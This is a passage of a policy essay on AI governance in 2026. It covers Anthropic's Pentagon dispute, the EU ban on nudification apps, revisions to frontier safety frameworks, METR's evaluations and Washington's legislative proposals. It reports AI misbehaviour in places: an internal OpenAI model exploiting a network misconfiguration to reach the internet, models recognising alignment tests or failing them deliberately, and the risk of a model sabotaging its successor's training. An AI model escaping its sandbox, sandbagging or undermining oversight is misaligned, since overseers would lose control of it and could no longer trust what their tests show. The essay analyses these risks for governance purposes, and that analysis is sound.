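Finding the Chinese models may be harder than replacing them. Anysphere built the main model in Cursor, its programming tool, on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and this became public only when an outside developer recognised the Moonshot model. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing, so spending records would not reveal such use. The chairmen therefore want suppliers to list the models inside their products. They would ban Chinese models from federal contract work and from high-risk operations in critical infrastructure, but would still allow much ordinary commercial use.

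The cost premise therefore holds more strongly in some cases than in others. A government can probably still get law-abiding companies to stop using a published model at moderate expense. The largest open models also need powerful servers, so officials can pressure the companies that rent out those servers. But no rule written after a model's release can ensure that a criminal or a foreign army has deleted its copy.

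### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can attach conditions to the model's use and keep enforcing them after release. In 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, decided not to accept such conditions from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

The *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling* shows that limits on the Department's use of Claude were in place early. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024. From March 2025 the Department used a special version whose terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department appeared to have no objection, and in July it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

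That autumn, while discussing a wider deployment with Anthropic, the Department asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed except for the two prohibited uses, which it thought Claude could not yet perform safely. The Department held that no company should dictate how it makes operational decisions. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept and said he would label it a supply-chain risk if it did not. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products at once, but gave those already relying on them, such as the Department, six months to do so.

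Two courts reached different results under different laws. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. But her accompanying order (Lin 2026) left the Department free to stop using Claude and switch to another supplier, a right Anthropic had never disputed. In August the California court set aside one of the Department's two designations.

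In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Department of War's exclusion of Anthropic by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law covers a supplier that shapes its product to deny some functions, whatever its motives, and that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views. The dissenting judge thought Congress had meant the law to cover deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms.

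The six-month phase-out suggests how dependent the Department had become after more than a year of use. That dependence slowed its exit but did not prevent it, partly because, as Hegseth told Anthropic, other suppliers had not raised the same concerns. Although the company's limits had been there from the start, the Department treated the general law as the baseline and the limits as departures that needed justifying.

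The case also shows why a hosted model differs from published weights. Anthropic said it had no remote switch for turning Claude off. The court replied that the company still influenced Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the Department could not be expected to keep using an old one. This continuing influence lets a developer correct mistakes after deployment, but the Department objected to it. A customer that does not want any supplier to have such influence has a reason to choose open weights, which would put the model beyond the developer's control.

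### The ban on "nudification" apps

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. "Nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, were already widely used. The EU gave this as a reason for the ban, whereas the premise that a late start constrains the rules would suggest that wide use makes a ban less likely.

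The EU's ban on AI "nudifier" apps is in the same 2026 amendment that delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties. The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include the ban. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) recounts that xAI's chatbot Grok then produced large numbers of non-consensual nudes, causing worldwide outrage. Negotiators agreed on the ban in May. The law appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July, so companies had a little over four months to comply. The Act's exemption for older high-risk systems does not apply to its prohibitions, so the ban also covered apps that had been on sale for years.

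Several things made a late ban easier here than it would be for most AI products. The harm had identifiable victims, mostly women, and was easy to recognise without a long study. Users had little standing to object, since few people would write to a politician to defend an app that makes fake nude images of their classmates, whereas Uber's passengers were happy to sign a petition for their taxi service. EU law already treated much of this conduct as a crime. The AI Act already had a list of prohibited practices that lawmakers had to review, so they could add to it without writing a new law.

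The ban also places little burden on most of the AI industry. Developers can still build models that can generate images. A company whose general-purpose system could foreseeably produce the forbidden images must take reasonable measures to prevent them, such as filtering its training data, training the model to refuse and blocking certain outputs. It can then go on selling everything else the system does. A nudification app does nothing else, so its maker can no longer sell it.

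Even here, existing products shape part of the rule. Under the amendment, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely, so a general-purpose developer's obligations depend partly on what its competitors can already do. If someone gets round the safeguards, the steps the developer must take depend on how it released the system, and the amendment gives open-source release as an example. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can block a new workaround for everyone. If it has published the weights, it can correct only the next version, and people who already have the old one can keep using it at home. The AI Act doesn't cover purely personal use, so the police would have to rely on criminal law, and they would first have to find out who made the picture.

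## AI commitments written before the capability arrived

In September 2023, when people mostly used large language models to chat, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. Nobody had built such a model yet. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Models have since reached or come close to several of the capabilities these frameworks cover. We can therefore check whether AI companies could write useful rules in advance and whether the rules still constrained them when the capabilities arrived.

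### How a safety framework works

A safety framework links a capability threshold to a test and a set of safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. Anthropic tests its new models for this ability. If it cannot show that a model falls well short of the threshold, it adds classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check what users and the model write and block dangerous material. It also tightens security to keep the model's weights from being stolen.

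Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level. In a post introducing the framework's third version, Anthropic (2026) recalls that it described levels 2 and 3 in detail at the start but left level 4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. This design partly answers Collingridge, since the company did not have to predict when a capability would arrive. It still had to recognise the capability when it arrived and know roughly what would make it safe.

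The framework was also meant to change what engineers worked on. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of the people who developed the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes the hope of creating "forcing functions". If a company may not train its next model until certain safeguards are ready, it has a strong reason to finish them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally graded each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. Under it, OpenAI would not release a model that still scored high after safeguards, or keep developing one that still scored critical. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added tests designed to give warning before a model reached a dangerous level of capability, but under its first version, the company would mostly plan its response after a warning.

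### The first stricter safeguards

Anthropic first applied its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. It had not established that the model could do so. OpenAI took the same step two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on the web, and also said it lacked definitive evidence.

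These decisions are the best evidence that early AI commitments can last. American law did not require the safeguards, which use computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions from biologists. Anthropic says the framework gave it a reason to develop stronger safeguards, including more accurate classifiers, and that the cost to the company was reasonable.

However, Anthropic had changed the rules shortly before they took effect. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level by the time it reached the level below, explaining that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. In May it narrowed the level 3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that a few employees capable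 of theft added little to it. That may well be right, but the standard did not bind Anthropic very tightly if the company could revise it in the month it first applied.

Anthropic foresaw the danger better than the difficulty of measuring it. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can't make a strong case that the risk is low. But passing a written test does not prove that a novice could succeed in a laboratory with a model's help. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

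### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment with a list of what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and a list of more demanding measures that it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

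Anthropic explained its reasons publicly. It argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It also said that the ambiguous tests had made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, and that the federal government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Anthropic added that some of the safeguards it had expected to need at higher levels looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND, for example, had found that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

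Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still commits the company to delay development in two cases. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models and cannot make a strong case that they are safe. The second is when all its serious competitors have made such a case and Anthropic has not caught up with them. Neither promise applies in a close race between companies with weak safeguards, when a delay would hurt Anthropic most.

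The other two companies had already made their commitments depend on competitors. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it said so publicly and the overall risk did not rise meaningfully. Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 version that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI's April revision also removed persuasion from the list of dangers it tracks.

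| Anthropic's commitment | Written | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter safeguards for models that might help novices make biological weapons | 2023 | Applied in May 2025, with a narrowed security standard |
| Stricter safeguards for models that can copy themselves and survive unaided | 2023 | Reduced in October 2024 to a prompt for further testing |
| Define the tests for each level before reaching it | 2023 | Dropped in March 2025, two months before level 3 applied |
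| No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | 2023 | Replaced in February 2026, less than nine months before Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research |
| Find ways round its own safeguards at least as well as outside testers do | February 2026 | Completed in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target |

Some revisions were corrections of the kind a rule should allow, not retreats. Anthropic reduced the rule on self-copying models because it concluded that the ability, at the level it had first described, did not call for stricter safeguards. In February, by contrast, it changed its commitment because keeping it unilaterally had become too burdensome or perhaps impossible. It did not claim that the dangers were smaller than it had thought.

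*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises it would not follow in practice. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the policy's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right, and together they are an argument for law. If each company's promises depend on what its rivals do, a law that binds all of them removes the reason to weaken those promises.

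### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold to its Responsible Scaling Policy for AI that speeds up AI research. If such AI made models improve much faster, dangerous capabilities could appear before anyone had tested for them or built safeguards.

Under the current version, a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost would meet the threshold. A doubling in the pace of AI progress would also meet it, if automated research plausibly caused much of the doubling and the trend seemed likely to accelerate further. Anthropic compares the pace with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI. For example, if a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, the overall improvement is ninefold. Doubling the pace would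 fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement.

Anthropic has conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In April 2026 it clarified that it meant twice the progress, because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed constant.

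The pace was just as hard to measure. In August Anthropic reported a less than twofold acceleration. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR, which had access to a private version of that report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

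METR also made its own estimate, that capabilities were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). A threshold of two is in the middle of that range, so careful people could disagree, on the same evidence, about whether Anthropic had met it. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, thought Anthropic had met the threshold (2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

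Anthropic's account changed over about two weeks, in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 9 November it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day the company announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

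The framework allowed Anthropic to act on expectations, which was sensible because benchmark scores can show faster research only after that research has produced a model. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR had unusually good access, yet its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

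At this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and for misconduct by employees or models. It also plans ambitious security research and outside review of its risk reports. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. The 2026 framework drops the 2025 framework's requirement that Anthropic stop if it lacks adequate safeguards.

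Anthropic slowed down anyway. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. No security incident had prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

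Anthropic's written commitment became weaker as the capability approached, but the company acted more cautiously than the new version required. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read the company's filing to mean that it would not slow down alone. The delay counts against that reading, but Anthropic can end the delay at any time.

### What tests before release can show

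METR's work on two of Anthropic's 2026 models illustrates what an outside evaluation involves. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not find the limit without harder tasks, which take time to write. Evidence from earlier models and from Anthropic suggested that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend, so METR judged it unlikely that the model could fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

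In September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

Behavioural tests have a further weakness, because the model may recognise them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that this may be more common than the company believes, and that models may have stronger hidden abilities. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that one pre-release model considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This does not prove that the model behaved better as a result. But if a model suspects a test nearly every time, testers have few cases that show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

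Tests can still detect many dangers. If a model fails at laboratory planning even when testers have tried hard to help it, it is probably not much use to a terrorist, unless it is failing deliberately. Tests are better at finding a dangerous ability than at proving that none exists, and they are worst at predicting what a capable model will do once it has real power. In the two-period example, these limits lower the chance that waiting will reveal the harm, though the case for waiting also depends on whether anyone could withdraw the model afterwards.

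### Models in use before release

A rule that takes effect at public release is based on the assumption that a model does little before then. But AI companies now use their strongest models internally, often to help build the next ones. According to Anthropic's framework, the near-term danger from a misaligned model comes mainly from this internal use, because such a model, even without customers, could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about whether they are safe.

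In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards (Lorica, 2026, *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*). A test just before release would have come too late to prevent the model from getting access.

Anthropic's risk reports cover some internal models, including any that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, but it publishes these reports only every three to six months. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and the model may be in use throughout that time. There is also a review before internal use, but Anthropic runs it itself.

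Internal use also creates dependence. METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so withdrawing a strong internal model would slow the company's own research. The cost premise therefore applies before the model has any customers, and the company that depends on the model also decides whether to keep using it.

### The proposals in Washington

Since the summer of 2026, politicians and companies have proposed several ways to replace these voluntary arrangements. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreed in September, is itself voluntary. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord supports steps similar to embedding outside evaluators in companies and giving them access much like an employee's. Anthropic already does this with METR.

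In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published the text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should run the tests. Opponents in the Senate have blocked a separate bill on 45 days of access to models before release.

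On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. The Next Web reported that under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic had argued publicly, in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that any such override should be "surgical". It admitted that the draft's wording on this was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

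Amodei's essay of 30 November outlines a stronger law, with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, so that states could go further in most areas, and opposes a general pause. Congress has not enacted any of these proposals.

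Anthropic has adopted a trial wait of 14 days for models that advance the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, contrasts this with the much longer wait Amodei wants the law to require. METR had about 14 days with Mythos 5.1. That is enough time for quick tests, which increasingly fail to settle the question, but far too little for a laboratory trial. Sixty to ninety days would let evaluators write harder tasks and investigate odd results.

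The main difficulty with such a wait is defining what it forbids. Lorica asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training system counts as AI improving itself, and whether the answer changes if the agent also runs experiments and picks the best results. Companies already use AI for most of this work, so a strict definition would halt ordinary engineering, while a loose one would forbid almost nothing. Lorica likes the proposal to test internal models before they help build their successors. He doubts another that would require several months of public use first, because public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to a company's research tools.

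Earlier in 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint that would strengthen the federal centre that tests AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint lists obligations that have to be met in order, without stating what must be in place before each one. The EU had the same problem when its duties for high-risk AI systems were due before the standards existed.

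### Regulatory capture and resilience

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The phrase means that an industry has shaped regulation to serve itself, for instance by demanding procedures that small competitors cannot afford. There are grounds for suspicion because Anthropic's proposals resemble what it already does, and its leaked draft would have made it hard for the government to block a model. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* also reports that an earlier call for a pause came days after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares.

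The charge fits some of the proposals better than others. A weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws would help the largest developers. A compulsory wait might hurt them, because if it applied only to models that advance the frontier, it would mostly delay the leading company while the others caught up. An author's interest in a rule also doesn't show that the rule is bad. DuPont stood to gain from restrictions on CFCs because it could sell substitutes.

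Other critics share the suspicion but want more regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and argues that the company winning the race therefore should not be trusted to set its pace. The record of the safety frameworks supports Karpf. Anthropic itself decided to keep its most specific commitment and to rewrite its broadest one.

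Governments could also rely less on controlling models and do more to build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan have argued that resilience deserves more attention.

Building resilience takes less foresight than setting a capability threshold. A company that sells synthetic DNA can screen its orders for dangerous sequences without knowing which AI model, if any, helped the customer. Screening also works if the customer used a model with published weights, a foreign model or a stolen one, and it doesn't depend on an AI company keeping a promise. People have to build such defences before an attack, so this is also early action, but it protects the target instead of restricting the technology.

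The approach has limits. Better screening would not stop a model inside a company from corrupting the training of its successor. Upgrading hospitals, water systems and old software takes years, and no single company gains enough to pay for the work. If AI research is moving twice as fast, defenders have less time for each upgrade, and delaying the release of dangerous models would give them more. Governments could therefore want both upgrades and delays, and OpenAI's blueprint includes a national resilience strategy alongside testing.

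### One unreleased model

Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next model until January 2027. The model has no users yet and no weights that could be stolen. The table compares Anthropic's current arrangements with what a law could require if it took effect before training began.

| | Under current arrangements | What a law could change |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | Anthropic assesses the risk and explains why it thinks the benefits justify it | Anthropic would have to satisfy an outside body before using the model internally |
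| Access | Evaluators see what Anthropic agrees to show them, and it can redact what they publish | Evaluators could have a right to test the model before internal use and publish their conclusions |
| Weights | Anthropic chooses how to protect them and whether to publish them | Training could depend on meeting a security standard, and the law could restrict publication |
| Who decides | The chief executive and one other officer, with the board and an oversight trust in some cases | A public agency could refuse permission, subject to appeal |

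The burden of proof, which lawmakers can assign before anyone tests the model, would probably matter most because the evidence is likely to be ambiguous. Suppose that after 60 days the evaluators think the model is probably safe but cannot rule out that it would sabotage its successor's training. Under Anthropic's leaked draft, the government would have to show a court that catastrophe was imminent, and would lose. But under a rule like the one for new drugs, Anthropic would have to show that the same model was safe, and might not be able to do so for years. Scientists and patients would then go without whatever the model could have done for them.

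A law could make the tests more informative only by giving evaluators more time and better access. An American law on new models would not retrieve weights that other developers have already published, or bind a laboratory in China. It could order Anthropic to stop using its older models in research, but the company would keep what it had learned by using them.

The new Congress also meets in January, so training will almost certainly start before any federal law is in force. A law passed during training could still come before the model's first internal use. Once training ends, Anthropic's own rule requires it to wait 14 days before using the model to help build the next one.
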